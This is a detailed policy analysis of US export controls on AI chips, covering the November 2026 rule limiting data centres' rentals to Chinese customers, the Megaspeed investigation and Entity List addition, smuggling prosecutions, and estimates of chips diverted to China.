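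Approval usually comes with conditions. When the Commerce Department approved large sales to Emirati and Saudi companies in November 2025, it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026). BIS's guidelines for sales to China also require the recipient to screen its own customers, so that a banned company can't use the chips remotely. A data centre therefore needs staff who can check ownership records and answer questions from US officials for as long as it runs the chips.

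### Replacements that BIS abandoned

When the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement. The first known draft appeared in July 2025, when Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department was planning to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, formally cancel the diffusion rule, and let companies from the United States and some friendly countries keep shipping without a licence for a few months. BIS didn't issue that draft, but the November 2026 rule has a similar design, with three more countries and a lasting exclusion for American buyers.

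Officials considered a much broader plan in early 2026. According to press reports that March, it would have required permission for chip exports to nearly every country, with stricter checks for larger orders. Orders of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a simple review. Above 200,000 chips in one country, the host government would have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI. That is half of a frontier chip volume, so any small state hoping to host a frontier site would have needed a deal between governments. The Commerce Department withdrew the plan later that month.

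The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December.

### Case-by-case sales to China

BIS adopted part of the same idea in its rule of 15 January 2026, which allows case-by-case review of licence applications to export some chips to China and Macau. The rule's ceilings, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X (about 20,900 and 6,000). A B300 is far too powerful to qualify.

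The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Total shipments of each product, such as the H200, to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test samples from the shipments. The more lenient review covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. In the same week, President Trump put a 25% tariff on chips that take this route.

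Under the rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai can get a case-by-case review, but BIS presumes denial if the company's subsidiary wants the same chips for a data centre in Lisbon. This probably reflects the rule's purpose, which was to allow limited trade with China under close supervision. But it means Portugal can't count on Chinese investors to bring even the older chips that Washington will consider selling to China itself.

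### Targeted licences or worldwide caps

The case for targeted licensing is strongest for countries like Iceland and Portugal. Under the diffusion rule, officials would have spent time counting chips in countries where they had no particular reason to expect smuggling. The caps also went out of date quickly. A list of risky destinations doesn't go out of date as quickly, and it lets an agency with a long backlog give more attention to the applications that matter.

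Smugglers can get around a list of countries by moving to one that isn't on it, which is one reason BIS wanted a worldwide requirement in 2025. The headquarters and customer tests address part of this problem because they apply everywhere, but they depend on sellers recognising who is behind a buyer. The Commerce Secretary can address the rest by adding countries to the list, but this makes the list less predictable.

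The risk to a small state is considerable, because the Secretary could add it to the list while a data centre there is half built. Even specialists can find changes hard to predict. Morrison Foerster says people in the field had generally expected some parts of the November rule but not others. The Emirates' new status is no more secure, since the United States can revise it at any time, as Squire Patton Boggs points out.

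Discretion can also favour particular companies. In its July rule on the Emirates, BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. The CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. The report doesn't show that the investment influenced the rule, but competitors can't tell what they would have to do to get the same promise.

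The diffusion rule's published caps seemed to offer more certainty, but the next administration abandoned them within months. No licensing system can protect a host from a change in US policy. BIS could still make the present system more predictable by publishing the standard for adding a country to the list and the steps a country would have to take to be removed. Malaysia would then know which safeguards to build, and BIS would keep its power to refuse a suspicious sale.

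## Limits on whom a foreign data centre may serve

An Icelandic company can order 20,000 AI chips without a US licence, but it will usually need one if it plans to rent more than a small part of them to a Chinese customer. The November 2026 rule added this limit as section 744.24 of the EAR. The section restricts who may use a chip's computing power over a network, while earlier controls mostly restricted where a chip went and who bought it.

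### Renting chips before November 2026

For almost 18 years, BIS treated remote computing as a service that its export rules did not cover. In January 2009, it answered a question about grid and cloud computing in a written advisory opinion. It concluded that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology.

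BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. It took a similar view of hosted software, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server did not count as an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

These opinions predate the chip controls, which made them more important. After October 2022, a Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could still rent thousands of them in another country. *The Wall Street Journal* described one such arrangement in November 2025. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 Nvidia racks, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, for use by the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. The buyer wasn't Chinese, Indonesia wasn't yet on the list of destinations that need a licence, and renting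 out the chips wasn't an export.

BIS had added a narrow restriction in May 2025, on the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule. It warned that a supplier could need a licence if it knew a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for a Chinese party's military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained unrestricted.

The November rule leaves the 2009 opinion in place, though Wiley Rein says the rule "materially narrows" the exemption. BIS controls the movement of chips to data centres that rent computing power to certain customers, but it still doesn't call the rental itself an export.

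### What triggers the licence requirement

Under section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips if it knows they are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers everything in entries 3A090 and 4A090 except high-bandwidth memory, and it also covers ".z" servers and related software and technology. It therefore applies to the weaker chips in 3A090.b as well as to Nvidia's best.

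The restrictions depend on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. Johnson instead describes them as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

The EAR defines knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability, and what matters is what the supplier knew at the time of the transaction. If a dealer ships 5,000 accelerators to an Icelandic data centre that has publicly announced a Chinese company as its main tenant, the dealer would have a hard time claiming ignorance. If the data centre instead signs its first Chinese customer a year after delivery, the dealer has done nothing wrong, but the data centre may then need a licence of its own.

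A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese group counts too. A company with a few Chinese shareholders and an Irish parent doesn't, although BIS expects the operator to check. Start-ups that move their head office from Beijing to Singapore are harder to classify, because the operator has to judge whether the headquarters has really moved.

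The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule covers direct and indirect access provided "to or for" a restricted company, so a data centre that rents 1,000 B300s to a Singaporean reseller needs to know who the reseller's customers are. The word "for" probably also covers a local firm that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, even if the Chinese company never logs in.

The usual 25% allowance for US parts in foreign-made goods doesn't apply to items that section 744.24 covers. A European manufacturer that puts American accelerators into a much larger machine can't claim the allowance, even if they make up a small share of the price, once anyone in the supply chain knows about a prohibited use.

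### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

A data centre can provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without exceeding the threshold of 12 million TPP, since each H100 has a TPP of 15,832. For B300s the limit is 200. Nvidia sells current chips in racks of 72, so three full racks, or 216 chips, would exceed that limit. The Indonesian deal, at about 40,000 TPP per chip, came to roughly 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold.

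A frontier developer's volume of chips, about 24 billion TPP, is 2,000 times the threshold. Even at their theoretical peak, 200 B300s would need more than three years to do the 10^26 operations of a leading training run, so no Chinese developer could compete at the frontier with a single cluster of that size.

A cluster under the threshold can still train a capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with 2.788 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. It used 2,048 chips, or about 32 million TPP. A cluster of 757 would have needed about five months to do the same training. V3 is far behind today's leading models, but it was one of the best open models of its time.

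BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which can be useful with far fewer chips than training requires. The limit can affect a large commercial AI service but spares most ordinary business customers, such as a Chinese airline that runs a booking assistant in Europe.

Like the caps in the diffusion rule, the threshold is fixed in TPP, so it will allow fewer chips with each generation. TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A tenant that uses 1,000 B300s for one day has access to the same 60 million TPP as one that uses them all year, although it can do much less work.

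### Linked data centres and several customers

BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centres", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among them. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including through digital links. If a company provides a Chinese customer with 100 B300s at each of three linked sites in Norway, the total is 18 million TPP and the licence requirement applies.

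Large cloud companies often run their data centres this way, so that customers don't lose service when one site fails. The definition could therefore combine sites in different countries. A small local operator with one building is at less risk from this than a company with sites in ten countries and a few Chinese customers in each.

It's less clear whether chips serving unrelated customers are counted together. BIS's summary refers to data centres that serve "companies", while its detailed explanation refers to "an entity". Two Chinese firms with 150 B300s each would be under the threshold separately but over it together. It's safer to assume that BIS will add them up, because the threshold is an aggregate one and the rule is about how much computing power a data centre supplies.

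Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for public comment.

### Customers who arrive later

If a data centre gets its chips by promising to serve only local customers and later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers, such as a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the data centre's owner, its operator or someone else, then needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase. The same limit therefore applies to a company that buys a second-hand data centre.

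Data centres that were already serving such customers when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Officials may take up to 90 days to decide on an application, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the deadline. The comment period ends about a month before the deadline, so BIS has little time to relax the clause.

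Operators that miss the deadline but continue the service will "face future export restrictions". The restrictions probably target future exports because an operator that continues an existing service isn't receiving new chips or changing the use of old ones, so there may be no new transfer for BIS to license. But BIS can stop the operator from getting more chips, which is a serious threat to a data centre that needs to replace its hardware every few years.

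### Licence reviews and the exemption for recommender systems

The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, as it has done since January for sales of certain older chips to China itself.

The rules therefore treat renting chips differently from owning them. If a Chinese group's subsidiary wants to buy B300s for a data centre in Lisbon, BIS presumes denial. If a Portuguese company buys the same chips and rents them to that subsidiary, BIS considers the application on its merits. The difference has a reasonable basis, since a Portuguese owner can cut off a tenant and an American official can ask the owner for records. But a Portuguese company that exists mainly to hold chips for one Chinese tenant would offer much less protection, and officials would presumably want to know who had paid for the chips.

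"Commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose products or videos for each user, are exempt from the licence requirement. BIS considers these less of a security threat than advanced general-purpose models. The exemption matters to hosts because Chinese shopping and video companies have many foreign users and need a lot of computing power near those users.

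The exemption depends on what the tenant does with the chips, which makes it hard to check. A tenant could run a recommender system during the day and train a language model on the same machines at night. The operator would see high electricity use in both cases and might not be allowed to inspect the tenant's data. It could ask for written promises, limit the tenant to software the operator manages, or monitor how the chips communicate, since training usually involves heavy, regular traffic among all of them. Each of these would make the service less attractive to tenants that value privacy.

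### A host with 20,000 chips

Suppose an Icelandic company has 20,000 B300s, with a combined TPP of 1.2 billion. Since the summer of 2026 it has rented 5,000 of them to a Chinese internet company that trains language models. That is 300 million TPP, or 25 times the threshold. The Icelandic company wants to buy another 4,000 chips for a German customer.

To keep its Chinese tenant at the present size, the company needs a licence by 17 February. It would have to explain who owns the tenant, what the tenant uses the chips for and how the company controls access to them. The new order is also a problem, because Section 744.24 applies to chips for a *data centre* that provides too much computing power to restricted customers. On a literal reading, the company's supplier needs a licence for all 4,000 chips, even though the Chinese tenant would never use them.

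The company could avoid both licences by cutting the tenant's share to 200 chips, 1% of the site. It would then have to find new tenants for the other 4,800, which bring in about $168 million a year if a B300 rents for $4 an hour. It could instead put the German customer's chips in a separate data centre with no operational links to the first. This might exempt the new order from the requirement, but it wouldn't help with the existing tenant.

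The result changes with the arrangement:

| What the company provides | TPP for restricted customers | Does section 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 B300s to a Chinese company | 300 million | Yes |
| 5,000 B300s to a Chinese company's French subsidiary | 300 million | Yes |
| 5,000 B300s to a Chinese company, only for a commercial recommender system | 300 million | No |
| 150 B300s to a Chinese company | 9 million | No |
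| 150 B300s to each of two Chinese companies | 18 million | Probably |
| 5,000 B300s to an American reseller that provides 300 of them to a Chinese company | 18 million | Yes, if the company knows |

An American-owned data centre in Iceland would have the same obligations. In Malaysia and the other four countries added in November, American-owned companies don't need the destination licence if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The limit on Chinese customers still applies to them.

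### Nvidia's conditions

Chip suppliers can also restrict whom a host serves. Nvidia reportedly checks its cloud partners' customers and allows Chinese companies to make up no more than 49% of a partner's business.

The ceiling is much looser than the new rule. If Nvidia measured it in chips, the Icelandic company could rent 9,800 of its 20,000 chips to Chinese customers, which is 49 times the BIS threshold. The ceiling now matters mainly for work that BIS has licensed or exempted, such as recommender systems. A ceiling just below half makes it harder for a cloud company to exist only as a front for a Chinese tenant, but it doesn't prevent such a tenant from renting many chips in a large data centre.

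Nvidia also has a legal reason to ask partners about their customers. If it learns that a partner plans to serve a large Chinese customer, that knowledge triggers the licence requirement, and if it deliberately avoids finding out, BIS can treat that as knowledge too. Nvidia and its dealers will therefore probably ask for customer lists, ownership records and promises not to resell computing power without permission.

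For a small host, a supplier's refusal can matter as much as a government's. A cloud company may never learn why Nvidia put it at the back of the queue, whereas an applicant that BIS turns down can use the agency's appeal procedure.

### Remote-access bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to give BIS more direct authority over rented computing power. The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item much as it regulates exports. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. This version will also lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

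The November rule does part of what the bill proposes, using powers that BIS already had. The main difference is that the rule doesn't appear to cover chips that never leave the United States, because section 744.24 applies when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A Chinese company that loses its computing power in Iceland might still be able to rent some from a data centre in Virginia. The bill would let BIS regulate access to computing power wherever the chips are.

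The bill would also make the rule easier to defend in court. Without it, a data-centre operator could argue that Congress gave BIS power over the movement of goods and that BIS is using that power to regulate a service. BIS would answer that end-use controls have long restricted what buyers may do with American goods. That is a good argument for new shipments but a weaker one for a service that began before the rule.

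### A gap in the controls

The main argument for the rule is that the old position made little sense alongside the chip controls, because a model trained in Malaysia is as capable as one trained in Shanghai and its developer can copy the finished weights home over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. In his statement for the Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar said China had been exploiting gaps in the export controls for years.

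Renting chips gives the United States some advantages over selling them. The owner of a rented chip can switch it off, the tenant can't take it apart or resell it, and the money goes to a company that depends on American supply. If a crisis began over Taiwan, Washington could cut off Chinese tenants abroad much faster than it could recover chips from China. These advantages are a reason to license and monitor rentals instead of banning them, and case-by-case review allows this. They don't justify leaving large rentals unregulated, because a tenant could finish training its model before officials decided to cut it off.

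### What operators can see

Cloud companies object that they often can't identify the final user. One company may own the building, another the chips and a third the cloud service, which it sells partly through resellers. Customers may also encrypt their data. The "robust due diligence" that BIS demands could then require the operator to question people it has no contract with.

The threshold largely resolves this objection. Renting 200 B300s at $4 an hour each costs about $7 million a year, and a company usually knows who is paying it that much. The objection is stronger when many small customers share a reseller. Fifty Chinese firms with five B300s each would together exceed the limit without any of them looking unusual. It's also unclear how far indirect access extends. If an American developer rents chips in Iceland to run a chatbot whose users include Chinese companies, the Icelandic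 operator can't tell how much of the computing power serves them.

### The status of earlier deployments

Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators can point out that BIS published the opposite view in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. Wiley Rein concludes that US export controls did not stop data centres from providing such access before November.

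The government has a better case when a data centre bought its chips for one Chinese customer. BIS describes the older headquarters requirement as covering chips exported "for" Chinese companies, and officials could argue that the customer was the real recipient. That argument is much harder to apply to an ordinary cloud company with a mix of customers.

The dispute matters because the EAR bans using or servicing illegally exported goods. If an old deployment was unlawful, repairing its servers could put the operator at legal risk, even after the Chinese tenant had left. The rule's unusual origin may add to the uncertainty. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A court might ask whether Treasury and White House officials understood the agency's earlier opinions as its own lawyers did.

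### Who chooses a host's customers

A host government may have no dispute with China and may have welcomed a Chinese tenant because the tenant's long contract helped pay for the power lines. Under the new rule, American officials can decide whether that tenant stays. The host state has no formal role in the decision, but it bears some of the cost if the data centre is left half empty. An operator with business in China also risks a lawsuit there, because a 2021 Chinese law lets companies sue those who carry out foreign sanctions against them.

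American officials can reply that the rule affects only large rentals and leaves the host free to serve everyone else. That is a fair answer for a data centre in Iceland that can fill its halls with European and American customers, but a weaker one where Chinese companies were the main reason to build. Under case-by-case review, two hosts with similar tenants could also get different decisions. A bank deciding whether to finance a new data centre can't count on income from a Chinese tenant until BIS has approved the licence.

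## Diversion through third countries: cases and estimates

When a Chinese company rents accelerators in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia, and until November 2026 US law allowed nearly all such rentals. US officials also worry about diversion, in which traders buy servers supposedly for a permitted country and then send them on to China, as some have done. Only the second practice moves hardware, and the two have different legal consequences for a host, though news reports often call both evasion.

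### Smuggling, false declarations and rental

Smuggling means physically moving a controlled chip to a barred place without a licence. It breaks US law wherever it happens.

A false declaration is a lie to the supplier, usually about who will use the servers. A host state can prosecute it as fraud under its own law, even if it has no export controls on AI chips. Smugglers usually have to lie to suppliers, so fraud and smuggling often occur together, but proving the fraud doesn't prove where the servers went.

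Rental involves neither offence if the customer is open about its identity. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data and built AI models on Nvidia servers there. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) shows that the Malaysian government looked into this as a possible way around US controls. But if their company only rented the servers for commercial work, it probably broke no US rule then in force.

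Rental is also common. Malaysian law doesn't require data centres to disclose their users, but people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

### What Megaspeed bought

Rental and smuggling are especially hard to tell apart in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, grew out of a Chinese gaming business, and took its present name in March 2023. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), it became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November. Late that year its owner, Alice Huang, transferred it to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company.

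By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). That came to at least 136,000 GPUs. If most were recent models, their combined computing power was nearly a third of a frontier site's. Megaspeed made most of the purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The diffusion rule was due to take effect that day, so a legitimate buyer would have had the same reason to buy quickly.

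The main public reason to suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips is that Nvidia counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values the missing chips at about $1.7 billion and, assuming that most were Nvidia's newer B200s, estimates their computing power at 111,000 H100-equivalents. The chips may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't count. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

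A more ordinary explanation for Megaspeed's Chinese money is that it came from a customer. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The firms pledged some of their assets to Apex as security. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the industry. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024, reportedly pledged its whole business.

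The arrangement looks like rental, but the pledge also gave a Chinese group a claim on hardware that it couldn't have bought without a licence. Apex would have needed a licence to take over the servers.

Megaspeed's ownership raises a separate legal question. C4ADS (2026), a report from a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was a company based in China, the headquarters test would have applied to all the advanced chips Megaspeed bought.

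### The investigations

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed's premises to establish who had the goods and what they were doing with them, which is known as an end-use check. They interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has led a criminal investigation since then.

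*The New York Times* made the inquiry public in October 2025, in an article summarised in ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). How the case passed from one department to the other is disputed. According to the Taiwanese report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the *Times* later wrote that Commerce had halted its own inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and said that senior Commerce officials had agreed to this. Commerce officials replied that those senior officials had not interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia.

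Singapore has been running its own investigation since February 2025 into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. It covers Megaspeed, six people linked to the company, and other firms. On 12 November 2026 the Singaporean authorities complained that they had received only "limited" help from the United States, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department.

The joint inspection could show only what was on the premises that day. To prove that someone lied to a supplier, Singapore would probably need American records of what the supplier was told and which servers it shipped.

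Much of the hardware went to Malaysia, whose government knew even less. On 10 November its trade minister said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company, and the prime minister confirmed that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. On 16 November BIS released the rule that put Malaysia on the licence list. A host state can therefore lose access to chips partly because of a case that nobody has formally asked it to investigate.

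### The Entity List addition

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List:

- **Singapore:** Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata, and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex
- **Malaysia:** Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand)

Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). The restriction covers spare parts as well as new chips, so it will affect the servers Megaspeed already has.

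BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but did not find that diversion had occurred. The EAR allow a listing based on risk, so BIS did not have to wait for the criminal case. No charges against Megaspeed have been reported in that case.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025, and it has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls. A full count could settle what happened to the 50,000 chips, though investigators may not accept one that Megaspeed has paid for. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use "all legal avenues" against the listing.

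Politics helps explain why the listing came in November. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted the listing for months but the decision lay with Commerce. Pressure on Commerce grew that month after reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the listing.

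Not every part of the group is on the list. For example, the listing doesn't cover Megaspeed's Australian subsidiary while the affiliates rule is suspended.

### Cases in court

No court has tested the allegations about Megaspeed, but prosecutors have brought charges in other cases. The US government counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations between January 2025 and November 2026. The table covers four American cases and one from Singapore.

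| Case | Chips or money alleged | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore server fraud | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia | Three men charged in February 2025; several adjournments that year |
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted | United States and Taiwan to an unnamed Southeast Asian country, then China | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one was a fugitive when the case became public |
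| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | $160 million in exports and attempted exports | United States to China and Hong Kong | A company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; others charged |
| Tampa front company, Florida | 400 A100s | Thailand and Malaysia to China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| El Monte exporter, California | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia to China | Two people charged in August 2025 |

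In the **Singapore** case, prosecutors accuse the three men of making false declarations to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, some of which went on to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the police had acted on an anonymous tip, not at another country's request, and that the case wasn't tied directly to US export controls. He didn't connect it to any Chinese buyer, as Fortune (2025) reported. An article from Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Hawaii, presents the arrests as proof that Chinese companies had built a "black compute network" abroad, but the charges don't make that claim. The servers may have reached China, or Chinese customers may have used them in Malaysia, but prosecutors can win without proving either.

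The **Super Micro** case is the largest. An indictment made public in March 2026 charges a co-founder of the American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men had a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim to be the final user, while many of the servers went on to China. Prosecutors also say the defendants set up non-working replicas to deceive inspectors, so even a physical count of servers can be wrong.

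The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Sun's plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't settle how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Prosecutors have given a definite figure only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went there.

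The headline figure for **Operation Gatekeeper**, a Justice Department investigation in Texas, also overstates what reached China. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee describes $160 million in exports and attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on a plea agreement. At $25,000 each, they would have cost about $44 million.

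The two smaller cases involve the same intermediary countries. In Florida, prosecutors say the defendants used a sham property company in Tampa to buy Nvidia chips for China (Fortune, 2026). In California, two Chinese nationals allegedly exported H100s and other chips without licences through a company in El Monte (Bloomberg Government, *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach*, 2025).

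### Estimates of the total

Court cases cover only the schemes that someone has detected. Three research groups have tried to estimate the rest.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

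The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS 2025). The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Its main estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Epoch AI, which adopted these inputs, gives the ranges as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each would make 120,000, close to the CNAS figure. The range is wide because nobody knows whether a typical seller handles hundreds of chips or thousands.

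The second figure comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Its analyst projected the CNAS estimate into 2025, so the figure isn't independent evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs "know your customer" rules to find out how much computing power China has and how China uses it.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One updates the CNAS method and gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The other starts from known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain and gives about 530,000. A simplified version of the second calculation shows how it works:

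1. Add up the alleged cases. Epoch AI lists about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which the Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000.
2. Discount the doubtful ones. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all of the remaining 30,000 leaves about 191,000.
3. Allow for false or exaggerated reports. Epoch AI treats reporting as about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000.
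4. Divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light. At Epoch AI's central value of 25%, the total is about 610,000.

The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. The same cases imply a total of 1.5 million H100-equivalents if only 10% of smuggling is detected, but 190,000 if 80% is. Epoch AI based its assumed rate of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. That is a sensible guess, but chip smuggling could easily be more visible than tax evasion, because a few companies make all the servers and journalists are looking for them.

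### How the estimates compare with the prosecutions

Epoch AI's figures put the cases that prosecutors have charged at about 160,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of its central estimate. Nearly all of these come from the Super Micro case, if the full $2.5 billion is counted. If only the $510 million that prosecutors trace to China is counted, that case accounts for about 29,000. Adding the Texas and Florida chips brings the firmly alleged total to about 31,000, or 5% of the central estimate.

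That doesn't refute Epoch AI's estimate, since prosecutors charge only what they can prove. But two cases make up nearly 90% of Epoch's list, and prosecutors have brought no charges in one of them, Megaspeed. Leaving Megaspeed out of the simplified calculation lowers the result from about 610,000 to 435,000. The evidence is strong that smugglers have moved tens of thousands of H100-equivalents to China, and fairly strong that the total is in the hundreds of thousands. Getting a figure above a million requires assuming that investigators have missed nearly all of the smuggling.

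Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap. Selling the chips isn't illegal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia. Some of the gap may instead come from legal trade, because customs services can assign the same shipment to different countries if it passes through a third one.

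Using shipment records, C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips. These figures cover only chips that the documents mention explicitly, so they confirm the routes but are a poor guide to the total volume.

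### How much of a host's supply is suspect

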